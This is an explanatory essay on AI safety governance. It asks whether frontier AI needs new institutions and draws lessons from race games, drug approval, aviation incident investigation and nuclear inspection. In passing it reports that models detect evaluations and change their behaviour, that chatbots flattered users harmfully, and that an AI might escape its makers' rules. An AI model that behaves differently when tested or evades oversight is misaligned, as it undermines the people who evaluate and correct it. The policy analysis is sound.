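# Does AI safety need special institutions, or is it a case of general governance design?

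## What governance design is, and what would count as a special institution

AI safety governance consists of the rules, organisations and practices meant to keep AI systems and their makers from causing serious harm. It is also meant to settle who decides how much risk is acceptable. The harms range from false medical advice and faulty software to large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that escape their operators' control. Much of the work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

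People disagree about whether this work calls for institutions built specially for AI. Some hold that AI poses the same kinds of problems that regulators already face every day, others that it has features no familiar body can handle. Part of the disagreement is real, and part arises because people mean different things by "special" and "institution".

Suppose a company has just trained a new model. Its own staff test the model for dangerous abilities, its own managers decide whether the results are good enough, and the company starts to earn money once the model goes on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier developers in much the same way. It identifies a "structural conflict of interest" in which the firm pursues capability, speed and market position while also judging whether its own product is too risky to release, and its safety staff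 come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

### Governance, institutions and design

Governance means the rules, bodies and practices a group uses to steer conduct and settle who decides. Governments supply only some of it. In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook on the subject, Dafoe also includes norms and behaviour that emerge from every part of society. By that definition, an industry's habit of publishing its test results is governance, just as a statute is.

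"Institution" has a wider meaning in the social sciences than in ordinary speech. In *Institutions*, the economist North (1991) described institutions as constraints that people devise to structure political, economic and social life. Some are formal, like laws and property rights, and some informal, like customs and taboos. In his Nobel lecture, North also included the enforcement of these constraints. In this sense, a speed limit and the custom of queueing are both institutions. An organisation with a staff and a budget is something more specific, and Hodgson (2006) discusses the difference in part of *What Are Institutions*. Most of the argument about AI is over whether to set up an organisation, such as an agency, a board or an inspectorate. From here on, "special institution" therefore means a body created for AI alone. A country can pass a new law about AI without creating one.

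Governance design is the work of choosing and arranging rules and bodies so that they solve a stated problem. Dafoe's version of it begins with the harm. The designer asks whose actions affect whom, and over what territory, and only then what an institution would need in order to change those actions. He lists six things to check:

- geographical reach
- authority over the subject
- legitimate representation of the people with a stake in it
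- technical competence
- institutional competence
- enough influence to alter people's material incentives

Someone who opens with "should there be an AI agency?" has skipped the first step.

### Four options

If a government wants someone other than the company to have a say in the new model's release, it has four options, which it can combine.

1. Leave existing bodies unchanged. A consumer-protection office that receives a complaint about a chatbot sold on false promises can apply the law that it applies to mattresses.
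2. Give existing bodies new powers or staff. Dafoe's example is the self-driving car. Traffic safety agencies are its natural regulators, but they need new ways of measuring safety, such as crash statistics for whole fleets and tests in simulators.
3. Create a new body of a familiar kind. The United States has a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants who audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with standards that the government approves and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.
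4. Create a body of a kind that nobody has tried. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a scheme under which a deployed AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, receives computing power only while the people it affects continue to authorise it. An everyday equivalent would be a delivery van whose fuel card works only as long as residents along the route keep approving it.

Whether AI needs special institutions depends on which items in this list count as special. If every departure from existing bodies as they stand counts, nearly everyone should say yes, because hardly anybody thinks a traffic agency can judge driving software with a road test designed for human drivers. If only untried kinds of body count, far fewer people would say yes. Brundage and colleagues want a new body for AI alone, which is special by the first standard but not the second. They call the challenges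 "substantial but not unprecedented" because companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and product-testing laboratories.

The difference between a familiar kind of institution and an untried one is a matter of degree. The scheme in *Resourced Authority* uses long-established devices: approval thresholds, quorums that guard against capture by one faction, and refunds. It is unusual because it makes a machine's continued supply of computing power depend on them.

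### New problems and new bodies

The question also conflates whether the problem is new with whether the body that handles it must be new, and answering one does not answer the other.

Aviation is the usual example of a familiar problem that was given a new institution. By the time aircraft carried paying passengers, railways and steamships had already shown that machines can kill their passengers and that owners may be tempted to save money on safety. The United States still gave aviation its own agency, the Federal Aviation Administration. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that this agency, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The case for a separate agency rested more on specialist knowledge and the need for a single authority over shared airspace than on any novelty in the conflict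 between profit and safety.

A writer may also see a problem as new and still recommend a familiar kind of answer. Dafoe lists the chance that a single hacker could take over an entire fleet among the new risks of self-driving cars. Traffic agencies did not face this risk when people did the driving, but he presumes that the existing agencies are the right place to start. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes a stronger claim of novelty. It describes AI as "an unusual regulatory subject" that will touch everyone's life, and it calls for institutional innovation. Yet it proposes giving ordinary people a share of decision-making authority through arrangements such as citizen assemblies and participatory budgeting, a method it acknowledges is not new.

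The choice of body depends more directly on how well an institution fits the task. Suppose the consumer-protection office had to judge the company's model before release. Its authority stops at the border, but the model is on sale in dozens of countries. The office may also have no one who can repeat the company's tests and no power to delay a launch. A legislature could fix some of these defects with a statute and a budget. Dafoe expects adaptation to get harder as the distance grows between the new task and the nearest competent, legitimate institution. In his example of outright failure, Congress has not managed to update the copyright law that blocks local libraries from offering free digital copies of out-of-copyright books. The copies would be an obvious public good, and there are parties willing to do the scanning.

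Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, a study of how governments might build institutions for AI, suggests that creating a new body fit for its purpose may take less time and political goodwill than restructuring an old one. She also warns that new institutions are hard to change and that early choices constrain later ones. Neither point depends on AI being unprecedented. The first favours a new body wherever the old ones fit badly, and the second is a reason to keep its mandate modest while experts still disagree about where the technology is going.

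### The problems that recur

Scholars of government have names for the problems that recur when some people must rely on, restrain or answer to others. Six matter most here, and the company that tests its own model faces all six.

A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party acts for another, knows more than the other and has different interests. The public depends on an AI company to find out whether its model is dangerous, but the company holds the test results and wants to sell the model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, observe that developers often rely on proprietary internal tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares such situations to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers cannot see quality,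 so honest sellers earn too little for providing it. Audits and certificates help because they are hard to fake.

The same problem arises above and below the company. A legislature that creates an agency to oversee the company is also a principal, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that agencies are more expert in their domains than the legislatures that set them up. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what people intend, as delegation too, with the system as the agent. Dafoe accepts the comparison but adds that an AI agent might surpass its principal in intelligence as well as information, so the principal may not know what to ask.

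*Harm to outsiders*, which economists call an externality, is a loss that falls on people who took no part in a transaction. If the model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the hospital has bought nothing from the company and agreed to nothing. The company bears only a fraction of the loss, so it has little reason to prevent it. Publishing its test results would mainly help customers, who can switch to another company, and the hospital does not have that option. For this reason *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that where the outside harm is large and well hidden, disclosure will not restore the incentive to take care, and liability rules must do so.

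*Collective action* is difficult when everyone would gain if all took care, but each does better by leaving it to others. Suppose thorough testing would delay a company's release by three months. The company might accept the delay if its rivals also waited. If they do not, it loses customers and the public gains little, because a less tested model is already on sale. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and that Google DeepMind says its framework protects society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. These statements are accurate, but a firm that wants to relax its standards can also cite them. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom in which one company adopts weaker or less checkable standards and the others feel pressure to match it, and they propose a common minimum that outsiders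 can audit.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public. It seldom requires bribery, because officials depend on the industry for information and sometimes hope to work in it later. Private inspectors face similar pressure when they are hired by the company they inspect. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, defined the scope, and could in some cases veto the publication of bad results. The public then has to supervise the assessor as well as the developer. Proposed remedies aim to reduce the assessor's dependence on the developer, for example by pooling the money for audits or letting a regulator rotate the auditors.

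The *pacing problem* is that a technology changes faster than the rules meant for it. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk-management standards for AI were written when systems were narrow and single-purpose. According to Brundage and colleagues, even an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

The pacing problem stems from a dilemma that David Collingridge, of the University of Aston, described in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. A government that writes detailed rules for the company's model before anyone has used it has to guess at its effects, but if it waits until hospitals and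 banks depend on the model, withdrawing it will be very hard. Stix's warning about new institutions has the same structure. An agency designed around this year's models may be just as entrenched when a different kind of system arrives.

*Legitimacy* concerns the right to decide. Even if the company's tests were honest, its results public and its rivals equally careful, people could still ask who authorised it to accept the risk on their behalf. In older industries, public authorities set the limit, often as a number. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and that the British nuclear regulator regards a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

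Frontier developers set their own limits and mostly define them by what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on a model's abilities and Google DeepMind's on expected harm, so the same model could cross one and not the other. They also found that Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one developer's references to "appropriate" and "acceptable" risk as vague and discretionary, and called for a stated maximum, ideally expressed as probability and severity.

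Anterola and colleagues offer a way to express such a maximum in numbers. For each route of attack, expected yearly harm is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, multiplied by the damage from each success. The model's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it. In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2 per cent success rate and a million dollars of damage per success come to 20 million dollars. If the model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes 45 million, so the model has added 25 million. Better data would improve that estimate, but someone would still have to decide whether the model's benefits justify 25 million dollars of harm a year, borne largely by people who never bought the product. When a company tests its own model, the seller makes that decision.

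## The argument that AI safety governance is ordinary governance

Each of the difficulties facing the company that tests its own model is older than AI. Sellers hid defects, rivals cut corners and inspectors grew friendly with the firms they inspected long before anyone trained a language model. Some people conclude that AI safety governance is one more application of a general craft. In numbered steps, the argument runs like this:

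1. AI safety depends on the conduct of people and organisations as well as on the models.
2. The obstacles to good conduct are recurring governance problems.
3. What works against a type of problem carries over to new instances of it.
4. So AI safety governance is general governance design.

Each step of the argument can be wrong even if the earlier ones are right. Someone who accepts the first two may doubt that remedies from one field will work in another, and someone who accepts the first three may still think the work belongs to AI specialists.

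### Safe models and careless owners

Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, gives two reasons why safety is not a purely technical problem. Safety costs money, for instance when a firm keeps a person in the loop to check what a system does. It is also a common good, so firms invest too little in it. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, reports a related view from its fellow Jeffrey Snover, who regards AI as one component of a larger system and wants people to make that system safe. A lorry's safety, for example, depends on its drivers' working hours as well as its brakes.

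Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who also works on AI policy, made a fuller case in a 2025 essay, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He argues that aligning AI systems with their operators' goals would be enough for safety only if the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if no catastrophe could come from systemic effects, where many systems and users together do damage that nobody intended. He doubts both conditions, and he expects powerful AI to spread until some of its developers are malicious or reckless.

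Casper compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have nearly solved the technical problems, since reactors reliably produce power and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. But the danger of nuclear war remains, for institutional reasons. Casper therefore sees AI safety as an ongoing task. He agrees with the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor that safety is not a property of a model, and he wants the field to prioritize government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparedness.

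In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Casper also cited recent failures of AI products. In 2025 a version of ChatGPT flattered its users to the point of sometimes coaching them towards suicide, and the chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Around the turn of the year, Grok also let people make fake nude images of others. Casper argued that the companies could have prevented these failures because researchers already understood such problems by the end of 2023.

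He also described two image generators. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filtered training data, filters on users' requests and a policy of banning abusive accounts. He has found no sign that any online community regularly used it to make fake sexual images of real people. Stable Diffusion came out four months later. It was about as capable, but it was openly released and its training data included a lot of pornography. Fake sexual images spread anyway, and OpenAI's precautions made little difference to the people shown in them.

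These cases support the first premise for the systems people have used so far, but Casper's critics worry about systems more capable than their overseers, and none of these were. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Casper's essay that without a technical solution, people will eventually have a recipe for ever more powerful systems that do not care whether humans live, and that it would spread because using it would be profitable. Byrnes thinks the world must either never build such systems or work out adequate safety practices and then make sure that developers follow them. He noted that some researchers handle dangerous viruses with poor precautions, but that this does not make inventing high-containment laboratories a waste of time.

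Casper answered that he was glad such solutions exist but objected to how much of the companies' attention they take up. He also said that alignment techniques are more likely than not already good enough. By 2026 he had gone further, telling Shapira that he would halt research on aligning superintelligent systems. His reason was the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines could lead people to burn more coal. If alignment research makes dangerous systems look safer to deploy, companies may deploy more of them.

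The first premise, that conduct matters as well as models, does not depend on any of this, and Byrnes agrees with it. But his objection limits what governance can achieve alone, because a regulator can't make a company follow a practice that works until somebody has found one. Another commenter complained that Casper had left out the danger the field began with, an AI with a mind and goals of its own. People would still decide whether to build such a system, but once it was running, rules for its makers might no longer control what it did.

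### Two developers in a race

The second premise is that AI companies fall short on safety for the same reasons as companies in other industries. In most industries, customers, liability law and regulation give companies reasons to make safe products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies have the same incentives in a weaker form. They pointed to hidden information and harm to outsiders, and found both problems in older products such as aviation software and cars with faulty brakes. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and they drew their diagnosis from the economics of product safety.

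*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that competition among AI developers becomes a collective-action problem only under some conditions, and that liability, coordination or the commercial value of reliability can change the outcome. Askell and colleagues similarly concede that a company entering a market late can learn from the leader's research and wait for clearer rules, and that companies have less reason to cut corners if being first brings little advantage. The premise that AI competition is a collective-action problem therefore has to be checked against developers' actual incentives.

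Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, can each test their next model fully or race to release it. The payoffs below come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to represent the view it opposes, that a country should hurry to build AI as capable as the most competent humans before its rivals do. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Birch tests fully | Birch races |
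|---|---|---|
| Alder tests fully | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 0, Birch 4 |
| Alder races | Alder 4, Birch 0 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

If Birch tests, Alder gets 3 by testing and 4 by racing. If Birch races, Alder gets 0 by testing and 2 by racing. Alder does better by racing in either case, and Birch faces the same choice, so both race. Each gets 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

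The same game describes two fishing boats on one lake if "the developers" becomes "the boats", "tests fully" becomes "keeps to a sustainable catch" and "races" becomes "overfishes". All the numbers stay the same. Complexity Explorer, an online teaching site, presents overfishing as exactly this game, then adds a regulator who fines each overfisher two units.

With that fine, a boat that overfishes alone gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding back. If the other boat is already overfishing, a boat gets 0 whether it overfishes or holds back. The fine therefore removes the incentive to overfish first, but gives a boat no reason to stop when the other will not.

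Other fines produce different games:

- With a fine of 1.5, overfishing alone pays 2.5 and overfishing together pays 0.5. Each boat does best by holding back if the other does, and by overfishing if the other does. This is a stag hunt, and trust or a promise that both can check may be enough to solve it.
- With a fine of 3, overfishing alone pays 1 and overfishing together pays minus 1. Holding back is now better whatever the other boat does.

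Bruns (2018) describes the same path in general terms, with a prisoner's dilemma becoming a stag hunt and then a game with no conflict of interest as the ranking of the outcomes changes. The same arithmetic applies to Alder and Birch, and so does the same practical difficulty, since a fine deters only those who expect the regulator to catch them. If the regulator catches racers half the time, a fine of 3 deters a company that decides by expected cost about as well as a certain fine of 1.5.

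### What the table leaves out

The table has no row for outsiders, such as a hospital that a criminal attacks using Birch's model. It also leaves out the people who eat fish, but the collapse of a fish stock at least ruins the fishers themselves.

People also dispute the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because they think a race raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not dominate the losers, who could steal the leading model or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since racing and restraint now both yield 3 against a rival that holds back. The change is smaller than that suggests, because racing still yields 1 rather than 0 against a rival that races, so it never does worse than restraint in their revised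 table. Their better argument is that the rival's choice is not fixed, since one country's decision to race gives the other a reason to do the same.

A table in which each player moves once also leaves out time and what the players can see. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when firms that care only about profit would do this without government intervention. In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the safety level, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A wider gap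 between capability and safety never lowers the risk and may raise it.

When the risk is low, the firms race, and it is not stable for both to keep a safe pace. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in the stag hunt. At high risk, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research favours pacing, but a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

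One formula from Fudenberg and Koh shows how much danger the firms would accept. Suppose that both start level with the safety threshold. They earn at least as much by pacing together as by racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the average rate at which disaster threatens if the firms race, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of top development speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, so the right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing down.

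In an invented example, racing makes both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year, and safe development is half as fast, so pacing gives 10 per cent. The two firms then earn more by racing together unless the risk of disaster reaches roughly 10 per cent a year. Below that level they have no collective-action problem with each other. The problem is harm to outsiders, which liability or regulation might fix but a voluntary pact between the firms would not. The second premise still holds, since collective-action problems and harm to outsiders are both old problems, but a designer who relied on the fishing table would have chosen a remedy for the first when the problem was the second.

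Secrecy makes pacing even harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. A fishing boat's catch is harder to hide because it has to be landed.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

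The experimenters predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The most reliable was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker, because being behind was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. If the first pattern holds up, reassuring people about what their rivals are doing may help more than stronger warnings about risk.

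This experiment cannot show how people treat harm to bystanders, because each risk endangered only the player who took it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares language models with people in races of this kind, and its payoff table is also not a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies earn 1 each in a round if both choose Safe, and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. Later, however, a company's accumulated risk may wipe out everything it has earned.

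### Do the remedies carry over?

*The Drama of the Commons* (2002), a US National Academies volume on shared resources, points out that the logic of overuse depends on assumptions about people's motives, the rules they live under and the resource itself. These differ even between fisheries. Fishers who share a harbour can talk, watch each other and shame anyone who cheats, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who sit in separate cells. A remedy that relies on this contact may fail between companies that guard their secrets.

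A defender of the third premise can reply that the same diagnosis applies to AI even where a particular device does not. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier, and four of them correspond to payoffs in the race table. Cooperation is easier when companies gain a lot if both cooperate (the two 3s), lose little if they cooperate alone (the 0), gain little by cheating (the 4) and suffer badly if both cheat (the 2s). The fifth condition is trust, which the table does not include. A designer can ask which condition is missing in any race, and then look for an institution that has supplied it elsewhere.

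A harder objection is that familiar institutions mostly learned from failure. Aviation, drug and nuclear regulators all changed their rules after accidents, and could do so because they had another chance. Shapira told Casper that this was their main disagreement, because Shapira expects no second chance with a superintelligent system. Casper thinks there is more room for error. He also said that even a sudden AI takeover would probably start with somebody who ignored known safeguards. He expects 10 or 100 catastrophes from carelessness or malice for every one caused by a responsible person following best practice.

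That ratio is a guess based on incidents that people survived. Casper himself puts the chance of AI doom at 5 to 10 per cent, against roughly 50 per cent for Shapira, and Casper would like to slow development tenfold. Someone with those views can hardly rely on trial and error alone. The third premise is weakest for a harm that might happen only once and strongest for small, repeated harms, such as fraud or faulty advice, where a regulator can learn from the first hundred cases.

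Another critic, commenting on Casper's 2025 essay, objected to the word "neverending". The critic argued that systems vastly more competent than people will change how institutions work, and that greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems. Humanity therefore faces a critical period of a few decades at most, after which today's institutional troubles will be obsolete. Casper replied that this seemed to assume ordinary institutions would lose control to some small regime, which he thought unlikely, and that people could use the idea to justify harmful acts. The critic denied having any such regime in mind, and said that governments had already changed with democracy and the internet and would change again.

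The race table is some reason to doubt that intelligence is enough. Alder and Birch reason correctly but end up with 2 each because their incentives are bad, and cleverer players with the same payoffs would do the same. Very capable systems might still help by making promises easier to check or enforce, which would change the payoffs. But even if the critic is right about the 2050s, today's institutions will govern the years in which companies build those systems.

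### Governance, or AI governance?

The question of what to call the work came up in an exchange beneath Casper's earlier essay, "Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI". TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to remake society or do catastrophic damage. Casper argued that the danger would end only if whoever controlled such systems kept out bad actors, had good intentions, stayed stable over time, knew how to align their systems and could recover from disasters. He concluded that this was largely a problem of AI governance.

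One commenter was not convinced by the label, because the problem sounded to him more like "governance" or "existential risk governance". He argued that if future technologies make irreversible destruction easier and easier, the world needs a way to live with all of them, not only AI. He did not think that the problem was distinctive to AI, that its solution had to involve AI, or that a community focused on AI should be the one to take it on.

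The commenter said he had written an older post on the same theme. *Handling destructive technology* (Christiano 2016) argued that learning to control AI only delays the moment when the world must coordinate, although work on control seemed valuable anyway. He made the same argument in the comments, welcoming work on particular technologies that might buy time.

Casper agreed that many useful measures are not specific to AI but thought many others are. He mentioned regulatory agencies, audits of companies and models, heavy paperwork for risky systems, pressure on the hardware supply chain, and avoiding arms races. He declined to say whether the problem was mostly one of AI governance or of governance in general.

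Most items on his list apply established methods of government to AI. Governments have audited companies and restricted supplies of dangerous goods for generations. Auditing a model, or knowing which chips to restrict, takes knowledge that bank examiners don't have. But aircraft inspectors also need specialist knowledge, such as an understanding of metal fatigue, and aviation safety is still treated as part of ordinary government. General reasoning about governance can therefore support measures that are specific to AI.

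More ambitious schemes also fit this description up to a point. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, describes an international "off switch". Countries would first build the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and might later use it to halt work on the most advanced systems. The idea of rival states limiting a dangerous capability and checking on each other comes from arms control. But nobody has run such a regime for AI, and its monitors would need skills that hardly any government now has.

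The argument's final step still has a gap. Even if every problem is familiar and every remedy carries over, the remedies may conflict. A regulator that hires from AI companies will find it easier to keep up with the technology but harder to stay independent of the industry. Publishing a developer's test results would reassure its rivals but might also reveal to criminals what the model can do. Other regulators face such trade-offs too, but a designer cannot settle them by borrowing the best answer to each problem separately. The conclusion also does not determine which of the four options is best, since ordinary governance design produced a separate agency for aviation and could do the same for AI.

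## What other regulated technologies show

The third premise of the argument for ordinary governance is that what works against a type of problem also works against new instances of it. People usually defend this premise by naming an agency, and say that AI needs its own version of a drug regulator or a nuclear inspectorate. Naming an agency doesn't explain why it succeeds, so a useful comparison has to establish what the institution does, what conditions make it work, and whether those conditions hold for AI.

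### Medicines and the burden of proof

In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviewed thalidomide, a sedative that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved. Clarke's *50 Years*, a short history published by the FDA, recounts that Kelsey found the maker's safety data incomplete and refused approval despite growing pressure from the company. Thalidomide left thousands of European children with shortened or missing limbs. American drug makers routinely sent new products to doctors to try on their patients, and the FDA ties 17 births of deformed infants in the United States to the drug.

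Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Until then, a company could sell a drug 60 days after filing its application unless the FDA objected. Afterwards, it had to show through well-controlled studies that the drug was safe and effective, and it could not sell the drug until the FDA approved it. When the agency is too overworked or undecided to act, a drug now stays off the market instead of going on sale, which gives its maker a strong reason to produce evidence that the agency will accept.

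The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes the stages that produce that evidence. Phase 1 tests the drug on 20 to 100 people for several months, mainly to find a tolerable dose and the common side effects. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 people and lasts one to four years. About 70 per cent of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33 per cent from Phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent from Phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that start get through all three.

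Drug trials can support a decision because a sample provides evidence about other patients. If none of 3,000 participants has a particular side effect, a statistician can be about 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. The inference holds only if the participants resemble later patients and the drug stays the same.

AI models often meet neither condition. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack, unlike a random user, will reword his request until something works, so 3,000 harmless answers reveal little about the next one. Some models, unlike drugs, can also tell when they are being tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites research in which models detected evaluations with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and notes that they can then adjust their behaviour.

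AI products also keep changing. In 2023 the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, published a commentary arguing that formal approval would slow weekly or even daily updates. The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices that use machine learning. Rost describes how a manufacturer can agree a plan in advance that sets out which changes are acceptable and which will trigger a new review. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 machine-learning devices by early 2025, but most do one narrow job, and about three-quarters are for radiology. When Rost wrote, the agency had not authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

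*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats clinical research as a useful model for AI testing. But it concedes that there is less agreement about what an AI evaluation should measure than about clinical endpoints, the outcomes (such as survival) by which trials judge drugs.

Medical standards are less settled than this contrast suggests, though. The FDA used to expect two large trials before considering an application. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that the agency now plans to accept one in most cases, and that former officials have concerns about how it developed the policy. More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had already reached the market on a single pivotal trial, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. Evidently, a regulator can require proof while experts still disagree about how much is enough.

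Waiting for proof also has a downside. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, claims that slow drug approvals cause more deaths than quick approvals followed by withdrawals would. Whether or not that is true of drugs, a regulator that holds back an AI model also holds back any benefits the model would have brought.

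### Aviation and the separate investigator

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious air accidents, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to change the rules. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that the board's investigators can travel to the site, read flight logs and maintenance records, and interview staff, but cannot regulate. After Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, the FAA imposed stricter requirements on co-pilots, who now generally need 1,500 hours of flying experience instead of 250.

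This separation leaves investigators free to criticise the rules as well as the airline. An FAA official investigating a crash might have to conclude that the FAA had approved a bad design. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of governing AI systems in use, warns that without such separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicise them.

Aviation also separates learning from blame. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) explains that under European rules, information from a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or sue companies. A mechanic who left a bolt loose is more likely to admit it under those terms. Besides the more visible national inquiries, airlines and hospitals run hundreds or thousands of smaller investigations each year, most of which take days or weeks rather than months or years.

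This is possible partly because a plane crash is hard to hide and the aircraft carries recorders. Many aircraft also share a design, so a fault found in one wreck can be repaired in the whole fleet. AI meets this last condition even better, because millions of people may use the same model and its maker can change it for all of them at once.

It does worse on the others. When someone follows dangerous advice from a chatbot, there is no wreckage to examine, and a record of the conversation exists only if somebody kept it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says an investigator would need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. It recommends that developers and the businesses using their agents keep this material and make it available. A legislature could require that without first deciding what counts as a safe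 model.

Even so, a proposal can misapply the example of aviation. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes an agency that could both gather the information needed to find an incident's cause and order AI companies to strengthen their security. It supports the idea by citing similar arrangements in other sectors, including aviation. However, aviation gives those powers to two separate bodies. There may be good reasons to combine them when a security threat is urgent, but the aviation example doesn't support doing so.

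The protection from blame can also weaken liability rules, which work only if victims can win in court. A hospital that sues a developer over a cyberattack would have to prove its case without the investigators' findings, and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. Lawmakers could protect what people tell investigators but leave the underlying logs open to the courts.

### Nuclear inspection and things that can be counted

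The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks the nuclear material within a country's territory, and its inspectors spend much of their time counting it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the rest of the system, which includes seals, cameras, and scheduled and short-notice inspections. In countries that have accepted an additional agreement, inspectors also take environmental samples.

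Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships out 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors find 88, the plant has to explain where the other two went. An inspector can do this basic sum without knowing how to build a bomb, and it works because the same kilogram of uranium cannot be in two places at once.

Rost thinks that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fail because inspectors can count centrifuges but have no equivalent measure of what a model can do. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. The tester may also need to be about as capable as the model, a requirement that doesn't arise when weighing uranium.

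Many researchers would count chips instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. In one, Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but they point out that chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the release of a trained model.

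The second weakness is that models can be copied, so the sum doesn't work for them. A plant that ships 30 kilograms of uranium has 30 kilograms less, but a company that sends a copy of a model to another country still has the model. Counting chips can therefore help show who could train a very large model, but not who already has one.

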